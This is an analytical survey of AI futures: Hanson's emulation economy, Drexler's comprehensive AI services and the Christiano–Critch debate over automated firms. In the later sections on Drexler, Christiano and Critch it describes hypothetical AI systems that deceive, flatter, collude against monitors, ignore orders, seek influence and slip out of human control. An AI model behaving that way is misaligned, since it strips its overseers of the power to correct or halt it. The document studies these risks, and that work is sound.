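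Hanson expects ems to do most of their work through "spurs", copies that start at the beginning of a working day and end or retire when it is over. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (Slate Star Codex, 2016) gives the example of a surgeon who doesn't need to remember anything from one day to the next. A hospital could save a copy of her after a good night's sleep, start a new copy from it whenever a fresh surgeon is needed, and delete that copy when it tires. Spurs cut costs by a factor of two or three, but whatever a spur learns on the job is lost. Hanson thinks ems would come to see the end of a spur as something like forgetting a party after drinking too much. Those who saw it as death would make fewer copies and become a smaller part of the population.

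Ems can also run at different speeds, and the cost is roughly proportional to speed from at least a million times slower than a human to a million times faster. Hanson expects a thousand times human speed to be typical. Slowing down makes retirement cheap. In Alexander's example, an em has $10 in savings, and running at normal speed costs $100 a year. Running at a thousandth of that speed costs ten cents a year, which the em can pay indefinitely by investing the $10 in a bond that pays 1%. The retired em then experiences about one week every twenty years, and is very vulnerable if a war breaks out in the meantime.

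Distance matters more to faster ems. An hour's flight feels like about forty days to an em running a thousand times faster than a human, so such ems would rarely travel. They can meet in virtual reality, but only if they are close enough for signals to pass between them without a noticeable delay. If a human takes a tenth of a second to react, this em takes a ten-thousandth of a second. Light travels 30 kilometres in that time, so a signal can go 15 kilometres and back, which is the limit Hanson gives.

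Hanson also gives an economic reason for ems to crowd together. When a city doubles in size today, productivity per person rises by about 10%, but the cost of traffic congestion rises by about 34% per person. Ems who meet in virtual reality avoid most of the traffic and keep most of the gains, so Hanson expects most of them to live in a few enormous cities. Cooling pipes would take up about half the space. Caplan objected that working from home had done little to make human cities larger.

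### Humans living on capital

Once an em costs much less than a human needs to live on, most humans can earn a wage only by serving other humans. Hanson expects them to live on what they own. Humans start out owning all the land, shares and patents from which the em economy grows, and as a group they could become extremely rich. He writes that anyone without assets, charity, government support or the ability to steal is "likely to starve". In 1994 he advised readers to diversify their investments and look for ways to sell part of their future wages.

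Hanson also expects humans to own a shrinking share of this wealth, because they would invest less well and spend more of their income. Suppose, for illustration, that they begin by owning everything, that total wealth doubles every month, and that human wealth doubles every month and a half. After a year humans are 256 times richer, but total wealth has grown 4,096-fold and they own only about 6% of it.

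Hanson's argument that ems would let humans keep even this rests on an analogy with pensioners. Workers today don't kill retired people and take their savings, partly because that would endanger the legal and financial system that protects everyone else. Ems who use the same banks and courts as humans, and who have retired and slowed-down ems of their own to protect, would have a similar reason to hold back. In the 1994 article he compares an em revolt to short people deciding to kill all the tall people. The short people would have to wonder who might be next. He concluded that people should let ems live and trade among them, since separated groups are more likely to fight.

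Seth Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, found this too optimistic. In *The Social Science of Computerized Brains*, a 2017 review in *Futures*, he argues that ems who were so much more capable, and so interested in profit, could surely trick or threaten humans out of their wealth. Caplan calculated that if each generation of ems has only a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, and about a hundred generations pass in one human year, the chance of a seizure in that year is about 40%. Hanson replied that he had called human survival "a reasonable hope", not promised it, and that he could say little about what happens after the em era. This doesn't answer Caplan's calculation, because Hanson's reason for ems to respect property would have to hold for every generation, and ems run so fast that there would be many.

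### A book arranged like an encyclopedia

*The Age of Em* is organized by topic. After chapters on assumptions and physical limits, Hanson covers wages, working hours, business, cities, clans, war, politics, law and love. He writes in the present tense, without characters, as if describing a foreign country. Baum thinks the book is best treated as an encyclopedia of one particular world.

Hanson calls this world his baseline. At each point he chooses the most likely option if one stands out, and otherwise the one that is simplest to analyse. Baum contrasts this with the usual practice of writing several short stories that cover a range of possibilities, as does the futures researcher Anders Sandberg in his *Review of Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*. Baum saw no reason for professional futurists to reject Hanson's approach.

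The arrangement makes the reasoning easy to check. A reader who doubts the claim about city size can examine the evidence about traffic and reject the claim without also rejecting the argument about wages. Stories such as *AI 2027* are harder to check in parts because each event depends on the one before it. Writing about a stable period also lets Hanson use economic reasoning about where wages and prices settle, which works best after an adjustment is over.

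But the book contains little about the adjustment itself and presents the thousand clans as already established. Baum notes that the creation of the em world appears in subsections of chapters 12 and 28, though it would logically come at the start. Hanson had argued in 1994 that much of the outcome depends on how that world is created. If scanning is expensive or computers are already fast when ems arrive, he wrote, billions of copies of the first few dozen people scanned might fill almost every kind of job. Their characters, their contracts and the laws of the first country to allow copying could then shape the whole society.

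Hanson also says little about how the em era ends. He thinks it might last only a year or two, until better AI, redesigned minds or something else replaces it. At a thousand times human speed, ems would experience one or two thousand years of history in that time, and no single event would have to stand out. For humans, the economy could go from ordinary growth to monthly doubling in less than a decade, and the era would then last less time than most governments' terms. Whether the arrival of ems counts as a decisive moment therefore depends on whether time is measured at human or em speed.

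Caplan estimated on Econlib that only about 2% of the book is about biological people. Hanson replied that very little happens to them during the em era. Caplan found this bizarre, since on Hanson's account they become fabulously rich almost overnight and stop working. He wanted to know what would happen to their families, religions and politics.

### How much detail anyone can predict

In a passage that Sandberg quotes, Hanson puts the chance of his exact scenario at "much less than one in a thousand". He expects his analysis to be useful in at least 30% of future situations if his key assumptions hold, and in at least 10% overall. If both figures were exact and the analysis were useless whenever those assumptions failed, there would be about a one-in-three chance that the assumptions hold. But both figures are lower bounds, and nobody could check them because Hanson gives no rule for deciding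 whether a situation was "usefully informed".

Sandberg warns that adding detail to a scenario makes it less likely but more convincing. He thinks Hanson's book works better as a vivid example from the middle of a range of possible futures, one that makes readers think about practical matters they would otherwise skip. He would like someone to look for the smallest change to the assumptions that would completely change the result.

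Alexander tested Hanson's claim that people have predicted distant societies successfully. One of Hanson's examples was John Watkins, an engineer who in 1900 predicted life a century later. Alexander counted 28 predictions and judged only eight even somewhat correct. Watkins correctly predicted telephones that could reach anywhere in the world, but he also predicted strawberries as large as apples and an alphabet without C, X or Q. Hanson's other examples mostly looked ten to thirty years ahead and often predicted a single number. This record is poor support for predictions as detailed as the book's two pages on future swear words, and Alexander found that level of detail weird. It seemed weirder to him because the book discusses cooling pipes and romance in nearly the same tone.

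Baum adds that other authors would often reach different conclusions on the same topics. Hanson spends several pages on prediction markets, which pay people for correct forecasts, and on auctions for complicated bundles of goods. He has long favoured both, and Baum suspects that Hanson built his hopes for today's society into the future one. Alexander notices this too, and compares Hanson's assumption that competition produces ideal institutions to Watkins's belief that English would drop its inefficient letters.

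Alexander also doubted that ems would come before human-level AI. Engineers built aeroplanes before anyone could copy a bird, and in 2016 researchers were still struggling to simulate a worm with a few hundred neurons, while AI programs were beating chess grandmasters. Hanson replied in *Alexander on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, that Alexander had accepted almost everything the book said about its main subject, which is what would happen if cheap ems were the next great change. Hanson claimed less expertise on how likely that was.

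### Which people get copied

Caplan's main objection was that if employers can copy anyone, they will copy the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics with almost no private life who are content to serve. Most of Hanson's picture of em society would then be wrong, because it is based on how typical humans behave.

In *My Questions For Bryan* on Overcoming Bias, Hanson asked how his book would rank on accuracy and number of predictions if a large sample of tenured social scientists accepted his premises and used simple, widely accepted theories to predict as much as they could. Caplan answered on Econlib that the book would be at about the 20th percentile for accuracy and at the 99th or higher for quantity. He said that no standard theory determines whom people would copy, and that if they copied robot-like people and treated the copies as slaves, at least 90% of Hanson's details would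 be wrong.

Hanson was astonished, and listed predictions that he thought had nothing to do with personality: copying would still push wages down and growth up, traffic would limit cities, signal delays would limit meetings, and short-lived copies would be cheap. He then challenged Caplan to check five random pages. In Bet On It's *Hanson's Predictions*, Caplan agreed with some passages, called others too vague to dispute and rejected nearly everything about clans and identity, since robot-like ems would belong to their owners' teams and have no use for clans. He lowered his estimate to "only 80% wrong". Five pages judged by a critic on his own premise do not settle the matter, but Caplan left the economics of copying mostly unchallenged and rejected the predictions about family life and politics.

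Hanson's theory gives Caplan some support. In 1994 Hanson predicted that the dominant values would soon be those of the few early ems willing to work for the lowest wages. Alexander went further and expected employers to adjust brains directly, giving workers the equivalent of a constant dose of stimulants, until ems were "effectively inhuman". Hanson replied that human habits survive for good reasons, since workers who take breaks get more done, a wandering mind notices hidden problems, and people who cultivate friends often do better than those who only work. He therefore expected early ems to remain much like today's most productive people, but offered no assurance about the long term.

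Caplan and Hanson also disagreed about whether owners would use force on ems. Caplan thought that because ems could not quit, owners would use pain or the threat of death, as Stalin did with the scientists who built his bomb. Hanson answered that slaves have seldom been impressive workers, and that fear does little to improve work that needs creativity or initiative. He also argued that when wages barely cover the cost of hardware, an owner gains almost nothing by refusing to pay them.

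The wage result holds either way. Suppose humans own every em, as Caplan expects, and the ems own nothing. An owner who charges $50,000 a year for a lawyer that costs $10,000 to run will lose customers to an owner who charges $40,000, and the price will fall to the cost, just as the wage did. The ems' personalities determine who benefits from the work, whether the ems have politics of their own, and how safe humans are. Caplan thought that docile ems would pose no threat, but that human-like ems would probably pose a deadly one.

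Sandberg thinks the argument about growth is similarly robust. Owners who can copy workers can turn money almost directly into labour, and he expects this to transform the economy whether the workers are copied brains or designed AIs.

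## Comprehensive AI services: general intelligence as a market of tools

Employers in Hanson's world copy whole people, and much of the argument over his book was about which people they would choose. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) instead describes an economy in which AI can do every kind of work without needing a mind that has wishes of its own. Drexler wrote the report at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, and parts of it respond point by point to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

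Most earlier writers assumed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task people can do, would arrive as an agent, a single system that pursues goals in the world and improves itself. Drexler started instead from the tasks AI systems perform. He called a task performed for a client, whether a person or another program, a service. In a definition for the AI Alignment Forum, Sotala (2020) wrote that a service "delivers bounded results for some task using bounded resources in bounded time". A translation program fits this definition however much it knows, because it turns one text into another and then stops. Comprehensive AI services (CAIS) exist once services together cover every task people want done, including making new services.

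### Research as a list of tasks

Drexler's central argument is that if AI can gradually automate and speed up every task humans do, it can do the same for AI research, which consists of such tasks. The better AI that results can then automate more of the research. The argument does not assume a machine that improves itself.

The research tasks differ a lot. One person invents a training method, another collects test problems, and another designs chips. None of them needs to know how to do the others' jobs. By 2017 software was doing some of this work, including finding better designs for neural networks. People still had to decide what range of designs the software should search, and Drexler expected that to remain true for some time.

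If a research project consists of equally long tasks done in sequence, and a task takes no time once AI does it, then automating a share *a* of the tasks makes the project run 1/(1 − *a*) times as fast. Automating half the tasks doubles the speed, automating 90% makes it ten times as fast, and automating 99% makes it a hundred times as fast. Computer engineers call a version of this formula Amdahl's law. It supports Drexler's view that research can accelerate without a breakthrough, since every automated task adds some speed. But an industry that automated its tasks at a steady rate would get most of the acceleration at the end, and real experiments take time and computing power, which would slow that last part.

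### Where the generality lies

Drexler's model suggests a reply to Yudkowsky's remark about an economy that could make toasters but not light bulbs. An economy doesn't need to make light bulbs now if it can build a light-bulb factory when somebody wants one. Drexler treated general intelligence as the ability to develop new abilities, which an industry can have even if none of its products does. *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (Drexler, 2019), a set of workshop slides, summarizes this by saying that the "C" in CAIS does the work of the "G" in AGI.

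Treating general intelligence as a market of tools depends on separating the ability to learn quickly from the ability to do difficult things well. People call both intelligence, but an expert who lost the ability to form new memories would still be an expert. AI developers routinely separate the two by training a model, freezing it, and releasing copies that perform tasks without learning from them.

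Drexler also suggested how to match a request with the right service among thousands. Neural networks often represent things as points in a space with hundreds of dimensions, where similar things lie close together. Online shops were already using this method to match searches with products in databases of about a billion items. Tasks and services could share such a space, with each service covering a region and each request going to the nearest one. A request that fell in a gap between regions would go to a service that adapts an old tool or develops a new one, which would take longer. To the user, the collection of services would look like one system that can do anything.

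### From a request to a translator

Translation was Drexler's main example of a service that could become superintelligent and stay safe. Suppose a hospital wants to give patients discharge instructions in Tigrinya, but no good medical translator for that language exists.

The hospital's staff describe in ordinary language what they need the tool to do. One service turns the description into a specification and asks about what they left out, such as what to do with an ambiguous dose. It can use a model that predicts what people approve of, trained on news, law, fiction and other records of people judging one another's actions. That model might predict that patients would object if a translation dropped a warning.

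A development service then takes components from earlier projects, perhaps a general translation model and a medical one, and proposes several ways to combine them. It trains the candidates on pairs of matching texts, rewarding accuracy and penalising wasted computing. Other services, built by different developers, look for sentences that cause dangerous mistakes, and bilingual nurses read the worst results.

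The hospital receives the best candidate translator as fixed software that takes in text and puts out text. The software cannot build other AI systems, because nobody gave it the tools to. When nurses correct a mistake, the correction goes back to the developer, who trains, tests and releases a new version. If a thousand hospitals use the translator, the developer gathers experience a thousand times as fast as one hospital could. Drexler saw the same advantage in self-driving cars. Tesla was then building about 100,000 cars a year with the necessary hardware, and he thought a car that learned only from its own trips could not compete.

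Nobody in this process formally defines good translation, and no program chooses goals for the world. Drexler argued that stronger optimisation makes such a tool more focused, because a program that does anything else will be slower than one that doesn't. This is a good reason to expect optimisation to remove behaviour that wastes computing, but a weaker reason to expect it to remove behaviour that uses almost no computing or improves test scores, such as giving reviewers the translation they expect to see.

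### An explosion spread across an industry

Drexler's account still includes Yudkowsky's feedback loop, in which AI improves the tools that make better AI, and he saw no obvious limit to its pace. But the loop is spread across laboratories, cloud companies, toolmakers and users. Drexler was therefore closer to Yudkowsky on how fast AI might improve, and closer to Hanson on where the growth would happen.

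A story about this future would have no scene in which the machine wakes up, because each tool is a somewhat better version of the last and no single one matters very much. There would also be little reason to include the familiar scene in which researchers try to keep a superintelligence in a box, because any system in the box would have equals outside it. Drexler expected developers to see small failures before large ones, just as small aircraft crashed before big ones did. Shah's (2019) summary of the report, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, explained that AI could surpass human abilities before any single general agent existed. If somebody built such an agent, it would appear late, as one of the industry's products.

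Drexler thought people could stay in charge without slowing AI development. They could set the aims of basic research and watch for trouble without taking part in every step, since this research produces algorithms and components that don't act on the world directly. Applications would need more human attention, but finding out what people want is part of making a useful product. Still, if research ran a hundred times as fast as today's, the people watching it would have a century's worth of work to follow each year and would have to rely on other AI services to pick out the parts that mattered.

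Although CAIS removes the need for one dominant machine, one firm could still become dominant. Drexler wrote that his model was compatible with one leading developer or with many, and that rapid progress based on private tools could open wide gaps between groups. In the simple calculation above, a company that has automated 99% of its research works ten times as fast as a rival that has automated 90%. A company like OpenBrain could therefore pull ahead by running excellent services.

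### Would a single agent do the job better?

The AI safety researchers Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah were among those who questioned in 2019 whether assembled services could compete with an integrated agent. An agent could carry its understanding from one task to the next, lose nothing in handoffs between services, and pursue a project for months without anyone restating the aim. If such an agent were cheaper or better, firms would buy it despite the risk, and CAIS would be only a stage on the way to integrated agents.

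This objection had some force at the time, because researchers were getting startling results from end-to-end training, in which one network learns a whole task from raw inputs and a final reward, and its parts are hard to test separately. Drexler replied that this worked for bounded tasks, but that no single training target would efficiently teach a system to drive, make witty conversation and do AI research. A driving system trained only on roads might seldom encounter a child chasing a ball, while a component's training on playgrounds would include many examples. He also pointed to a translation network, described by Google in 2017, in which one part passed pieces of sentences to a few "experts" chosen from thousands. The experts specialised during training without anyone assigning them specialties.

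The prediction about separate tools looks weaker now that one language model can converse, translate and write programs, but Drexler's argument does not depend on tools being narrow. A model with broad knowledge can still do one limited job at a time for a client.

More depends on whether clients will want AI systems with open-ended goals. Drexler thought they would gain little from them, because services could do on request whatever a self-directed agent could do. This is convincing for a client who wants a bridge or a vaccine, but less so for one who wants to get rich, whose ideal tool might look constantly for new ways to make money without asking for approval. Drexler thought people might well build such money-maximising agents, and that they posed especially difficult problems.

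Competition might also push people to hand decisions over to AI systems. Drexler expected this to happen with fast, tactical decisions such as guiding missiles or trading shares. He thought leaders could still make strategic decisions themselves, because they would have time to choose and a system that can make an excellent decision can also offer several excellent options. This assumes that a leader who takes a day to choose does not lose to a rival who lets the system choose immediately.

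### Harmful services and dangerous agents

Drexler thought his approach made it easier to deal with what AI systems might choose to do, but left open how people might use them. Better services would help criminals and hostile states as well as hospitals.

AI services can harm people even when no one intends it. Suppose a service advises people on their savings. Plan A would gain a client $1,000, but only half of clients follow it because it is dull. Plan B would gain a client $700, and with a flattering presentation 90% follow it. Plan A therefore gains an average of $500 per client advised, and plan B gains $630. If developers train the adviser to maximise this average, it will learn to recommend plan B and to flatter. Drexler's solution was to train the adviser on how well a plan works for those who follow it, which favours plan A and doesn't reward persuasion. But he conceded that competition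 may favour the seductive product anyway, as it favours news that spreads whether or not it is true.

Drexler's larger concession was that people with services that can build any kind of AI can ask them to build a self-improving agent with open-ended goals. He wrote that there is "no bright line between safe CAI services and unsafe AGI agents", and that somebody will probably build AGI unless others actively prevent it. In his model, dangerous agents are therefore less necessary but easier to build.

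In Drexler's account, the danger from a superintelligent agent depends on what else exists when it appears. The first such agent has no equals in the older stories, but in his it faces services of similar ability, some of which guard against it. Abilities that Bostrom called superpowers, such as superhuman hacking, give an agent power only while others lack them. Drexler proposed preparing by simulating contests between attackers and defenders, under conditions that favour the attackers, and then deploying the successful defences on a large scale. The defenders would also need surveillance good enough to limit what any untrusted group could do physically. Such a world might safely contain hostile agents, but someone would have to build the defences in time, and governments would have to agree on who carries out the surveillance. Drexler acknowledged that his sketch raised more questions than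 it could explore.

AIs that are supposed to check one another might also collude. Drexler thought collusion would be fragile if the systems were numerous, had different training and information, and did opposing jobs. Suppose ten critics examine a deceptive plan, and each has a 30% chance of exposing it. If they succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one exposes it is about 97% (1 − 0.7¹⁰). If they are copies of one model with identical blind spots, the chance that any of them exposes it is still 30%. Drexler's argument therefore depends on variety among the services, and a market in which most products are built on two or three underlying models might not have enough.

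### Drexler's hypercapable world

Drexler developed these ideas further in comments on the Alignment Forum, where he described an "open agency" approach under which people need to understand an AI system's proposals but have less need to understand how it produced them. In *AI Prospects*, a series of online essays, he then moved from the design of AI systems to what governments should do with them. He argued there in October 2024 that coherent strategies need coherent scenarios.

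Drexler's essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World* brings together two years of this work and 27 articles. A hypercapable world has an enormously expanded capacity to design, produce and deploy complicated systems. Drexler compares steering that capacity to running a large institution. Planners produce competing options, people in authority choose one, separate units carry out limited jobs on a budget, and monitors report problems. People have sent spacecraft to the Moon this way, though no one understood every part. He would use AI systems in all of these roles, but people would make the main choices with AI advice.

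He also thinks that abundance weakens the reasons for an AI race. He assumes that the value of wealth is logarithmic, so each doubling is worth the same amount. Suppose two powers each own half of the world's wealth, and AI can multiply the total by a thousand. If they cooperate, each ends up with 500 times the present total. If one tries to dominate, it gets 900 times the present total if it succeeds and keeps its present half if it fails. A power that valued each dollar equally would take the gamble if the risk of failure were below about 44%. A power that valued wealth logarithmically would refuse if the risk were above about 8%.

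A government may care less about how rich it is than about whether a richer rival could attack it. Drexler accepts that abundance does not solve this problem, and adds two remedies: arrangements that let rivals verify each other's activities without exposing every secret, and the rapid deployment of defensive weapons. "Predictions and odds are for spectators; participants weigh options", he writes. He assumes a good outcome and works out what it would require, without claiming that any of this is likely.

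*How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic guide, treats his rejection of anthropomorphism, the habit of thinking of AI as a kind of person, as central to his view. According to an automated summary on the EA Forum, the guide also says he writes too little about when people would still want agents, how far wealth would concentrate, and how a hypercapable world could fail. One LessWrong reader complained that one piece, *AI Prospects: Understanding Options in a Hypercapable World*, was mostly "vague big metaphors that fail to explain anything mechanistically", though the same discussion includes a concession that the piece was not typical of his writing. The 2019 report does describe how developers train, test and combine systems. The complaint applies more to the essays' account of how rival governments would come to cooperate.

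### General ability from a network of agents

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) cite Drexler and take the idea of distributed intelligence in a more worrying direction. They suggest that AGI may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents that have complementary skills but are not individually AGIs. The agents might form groups, as people form corporations, and some groups could be fully automated firms. They might also trade in markets, where prices combine information that no single trader has. In another 2025 paper, the same research group called such markets "virtual agent economies".

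This creates a problem for safety testing. Suppose a dangerous project has five steps, and a laboratory tests five agents that can each do only one. Every agent passes. Then someone adds a sixth agent that can do none of the steps but is good at finding agents, giving them work and paying them, and the group can now complete the project. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), a proposal for governing economies of AI agents, lists this as a gap in its design and calls for monitoring that could detect general ability in a network as well as in a single agent.

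Drexler's services do limited jobs for clients, while these agents act in a market on their own incentives and information. The more the services in a CAIS economy resemble such agents, the less Drexler's reasons for confidence apply. Drexler himself wrote in 2019 that services working together might develop risky, agent-like behaviour that nobody intended, and that researchers needed to study how to avoid it. He also warned that autonomous corporations could create enormous risks if they used a broad understanding of the world to pursue profit without constraint.

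## Automated firms that slip out of human control

Three years before Drexler warned about autonomous corporations, Alexander described an economy of them in Slate Star Codex's *Ascended Economy?* (2016), a follow-up to his review of Hanson's book. His example is a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The company exists to make money, but everybody involved wants the money for something. The inventor wants to improve the human race, the workers want to support their families, the chief executive wants a yacht, and the shareholders want a comfortable retirement. The final customer is a mother who buys a car to take her child to soccer practice.

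Now the company replaces the inventor with an algorithm that searches for better batteries, the workers with robots, and the chief executive with a program. Each change raises profits. Later an automated investment fund buys the shares, and the company switches to making batteries for trucks that carry raw materials between other automated companies. By then its work has no connection with anything a person wants. If this happened everywhere, companies could keep building mines, railways and robot factories for one another, and measured economic growth would be high. Alexander called this an "ascended economy".

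It is easier to imagine automating a company than to see how its human customers would disappear, and Alexander himself had doubts about the second step. He could imagine a small closed loop in which one company makes mining robots and sells them for steel, while another makes steel and sells it for mining robots. But the first companies had to sell to people, the next could sell to companies that sold to people, and so on, so nobody had a reason to build such a loop. Tracing a company's ownership back far enough should also lead to a human. He concluded that humans could drop out only by accident, for instance if a hundred companies stood between a mine and the nearest person and each had slightly different goals from the company it served. If each link preserved 99% of the previous one's goals, about 37% would remain at the end (0.99¹⁰⁰).

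Alexander also thought such companies would be very hard to regulate. An automated taxi app could pay a bounty to anyone who lent it computing power, and a government that banned it would have to arrest every driver and passenger. But he did not expect this future, because he thought superintelligence would probably emerge suddenly in a laboratory before anyone could build an economy around it.

### Getting what you can measure

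In the first part of *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano attributes the drift out of human control to a systematic cause rather than to accident. Machine learning relies on trial and error, so it works best on goals that people can measure quickly. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try thousands of messages and see which ones work. Helping Bob decide whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants is much harder, because no quick test shows whether the help was good. Better AI widens the gap between how well people can pursue easily measured goals and how well they can pursue the others.

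Institutions can already meet a target without achieving its purpose, as when a police force lowers reported crime by discouraging reports. Christiano expects AI to make such shortcuts far more effective. Companies would raise profits by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Investors would try to use their growing fortunes to change the world, and their advisers would persuade them that they had succeeded. For a while people would notice each problem and fix it with a new measure or a ban. Eventually the fixes would become too complicated for people to work out, so AI systems would take over that work too, pursuing some simple measure of their own.

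People would get richer for a time, and experts would disagree about whether anything was wrong. Countries that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. Christiano, who called this scenario "going out with a whimper", doubted that there would be "any discrete point where consensus recognizes that things have gone off the rails".

In the second part of Christiano's post, civilisation goes out "with a bang". Training produces some systems that seek influence for its own sake and behave well as long as that helps them gain it. Once people depend so heavily on automation that they could not recover if much of it failed at once, a war or a cyberattack sets off a cascade of failures, and these systems stop cooperating. A slow drift can therefore end in a decisive moment. Christiano also described a quieter ending, in which military leaders give an order and the machines ignore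 it.

He presented both parts as the problems people would face if researchers failed to solve intent alignment, which means getting an AI to try to do what its user wants. Critch's story starts instead from the worry that competition could do the damage even if researchers mostly succeeded.

### The production web

In the first version of Critch's story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, researchers publish an algorithm that combines language skills with planning. Competing technology companies use it to sell "management assistants", which study a firm's cash flow, messages and staff relations and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can do nearly all of their work, even settling disputes between employees, and firms that don't use it fall behind.

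The most automated firms then find that they do business fastest with one another. Firms in materials, property, construction and utilities begin to trade with each other and with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. Together they form a network that can run without outside input. One member adapts the assistant to do engineering, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years, software and robots replace the human workers at most of these firms, and the workers leave with generous retirement packages.

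Each firm now aims, roughly, to produce as much as possible, but its real objective is a huge, unreadable set of numbers that developers tuned early on, when the aim was good business practice. Goods become very cheap. The firms find banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, so auditors lose the records they need to understand what is going on. Board members can no longer tell whether the firms serve people or merely keep them happy. Nobody can win a case against the firms, because competition cases depend on showing harm to consumers, and consumers are doing well. People agree that something is wrong only when it is too late. The firms no longer need to please anyone, and they gradually use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that humans need but machines don't.

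### Why Critch tells it three times

Critch also tells a version of the slow story in which engineers lose their jobs before managers, and another in which banks and regulators try harder to keep up.

| | First version | Second version | Third version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated first | Management | Engineering | Management |
| Automated next | Engineering | Management | Engineering |
| Payments | Firms leave the banks for digital currencies | As in the first | Some banks automate and keep the firms' business |
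| Governments | Lose track of the firms | As in the first | Demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules boom and the others loosen theirs or fall behind |
| Ending | Humans die out | Humans die out | Humans die out, after governments find that a shutdown would mean civil war |

The repetition illustrates what he calls a robust agent-agnostic process (RAAP), which tends to reach the same result whichever agents carry out its steps. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, so the process is robust. The people at the front may change places with those at the back, so it is also agent-agnostic. Someone who wants to keep one friend away from the restaurant may find it easier to change the whole group's mind.

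Critch thinks a robust agent-agnostic process (RAAP) probably has a control loop that brings it back on course after a disturbance. In the production web, that loop is competition to produce more. It removes slower methods wherever they occur, so it makes little difference whether firms automate management or engineering first. One explanation of the ending is that many agents each played a part, which suggests giving every agent a strong preference for human survival. Another is competitive pressure, which suggests finding ways for firms to compete less and cooperate more. Critch thinks both explanations are correct and both remedies are probably necessary. He also thinks some RAAPs are good, and would like to see one in which regulators compete to find better ways of controlling AI.

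The three versions make Critch's meaning clear, but they are weak evidence that the ending is robust. He changes the order of events and the actors but always assumes that a firm or country that holds back soon loses. That may not hold, because large firms can stay inefficient for decades, customers can boycott, and some industries have few competitors. A harder test would change the competitive pressure, for example by supposing that the biggest economies agree on a rule and enforce it. The third version comes closest, but in it the rules fail because countries undercut one another, and whether they would is the point in question.

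### The faster versions

Critch included fast stories partly because machines make more of the decisions in them, so computer scientists can specify more of what happens. In his flash war story, the robust process is answering each threat with a bigger one. Better sensors would make an accidental war less likely, but the two countries would still distrust each other and have no way to back down.

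The automated organisations in his flash economy succeed largely by being generous. They first arrange profitable deals and take a cut. Around day 90, some begin running anonymous news sites that leak true information about companies, chosen to make those companies more willing to do business with them. One organisation buys control of large property firms and hires 100,000 carpenters, who use robots to build 10,000 free houses a day. By the end of the year, robots have replaced the carpenters and build 100,000 houses a day. Homeowners who might object to falling house prices receive cars and yachts. In the second year, another organisation arranges worldwide nuclear disarmament, sending armed drones to visit some reluctant leaders, and the public celebrates. Some officials worry, but governments respond more slowly than they would to a pandemic because the organisations seem to be doing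 good. The three that end up covering the planet with factories divide it among themselves to avoid a war.

This helps with a weakness in the slow versions, where it can seem strange that so few people object. In the flash economy, people have good reasons to be pleased with the change until the factories spread, and those who would lose from it receive compensation.

### At which decision does the firm stop serving its owners?

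Christiano objected in 2021 that Critch's story left out the most important step. He asked why a company aligned with its shareholders would try to maximise production, when shareholders want something they can use. Competition pushes firms to automate and reinvest, but a firm that served its owners would do the same and still hand over its resources when they asked. He wanted Critch to identify the decision at which the firm stops handing them over. If food and oxygen were running out, an AI that could keep factories supplied with electricity could put the same effort into keeping its owners alive.

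In Critch's account, company boards gradually give up control to automated chief executives. At first the AI meets regularly with the directors, who correct its course. These meetings slow the company down, so the directors increasingly tell it to act without them. The AI may even warn that its decisions will match their wishes less well, but they tell it to go ahead because rivals are doing the same. Every board wishes the others would stop, but they fail to reach an agreement, partly because of antitrust law. No single decision betrays the shareholders, and each board approves every small loss of control. Critch called this a failure of bargaining.

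Christiano replied that standard examples of misalignment include an AI that keeps people content with each decision while moving further from what they want, and an AI that takes someone's property and doesn't return it on request. If either happens in the boardroom, better alignment research would prevent it.

The reply is strong because a board can stop reviewing decisions in advance and still keep the power to halt the company and take its money out. Reviews take time, so competition gives firms a good reason to drop them. Keeping the power to halt puts a firm at little disadvantage until someone uses it, and an AI that was trying to serve the board would preserve that power and say when it was needed. Critch's argument requires the board to lose both. That could happen if trading partners preferred firms whose owners couldn't cancel a deal, or if the directors understood so little that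 they never knew when to intervene, but his answer doesn't show that either of these would happen.

They also disagreed about how much it costs to look after people. Christiano estimated that an investor who saves 95% of their income while everyone else saves 99% would lose about half their share of the world while the economy grew 10,000-fold. If the growth rate of wealth is proportional to the saving rate, the investor's wealth grows about 6,900-fold (10,000 to the power 0.95/0.99), so their share falls by less than a third, which strengthens his point. Critch agreed that the long-run cost of supporting humans was tiny, but he worried about the early period, when a ruthless business culture inside one country might gain small advantages that nobody thought worth regulating. The easiest way for a rival country to keep up would be to copy that culture or invest in it.

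Christiano asked why the ruthless businesses would cooperate better than the countries could. He argued that American widget makers that gave their methods to Chinese ones would lose money and the market would select against them. Critch replied that two monopolies might lower their prices to each other if both gained. His reply shows that such deals are possible, but he had no example of producers in rival countries cooperating well enough to overwhelm both countries.

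The researcher Carl Shulman added that a few governments could stop the process. The United States and its main allies had economies worth over $40 trillion and China's was worth over $14 trillion, out of a world total of more than $130 trillion. These governments have regulated companies and invaded small countries for much weaker reasons than human extinction. If their AI advisers were honest, the leaders would know what was coming, and there would be few enough of them to make a deal. Critch still put the chance of a race between cultures that ends in human extinction at 10% or more this century, compared with about 3% at most for a takeover by one power.

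The dispute was partly about what researchers should work on. Critch wanted newcomers to work on cooperation between AI systems and institutions because he thought companies would fund alignment research anyway. Christiano thought that alignment was easier to make progress on, and that aligned AI could help solve cooperation problems.

### A million nearly perfect decisions

Critch also objected to calling an AI simply "aligned" or "misaligned". He thinks alignment comes in degrees, and that it is dangerous to treat a number close to 1 as if it were 1. Raising 0.9999 to the millionth power gives about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, whereas 1 to any power is still 1. If an automated chief executive makes a million decisions, each with a 99.99% chance of being acceptable to its owners, about a hundred will be unacceptable, and the chance that none will be is negligible.

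This calculation assumes that the errors are independent. If they all come from one hidden flaw, so that the decisions are either all acceptable or all unacceptable, the chance of no error stays at 99.99%, but in the other 0.01% of cases every decision is unacceptable.

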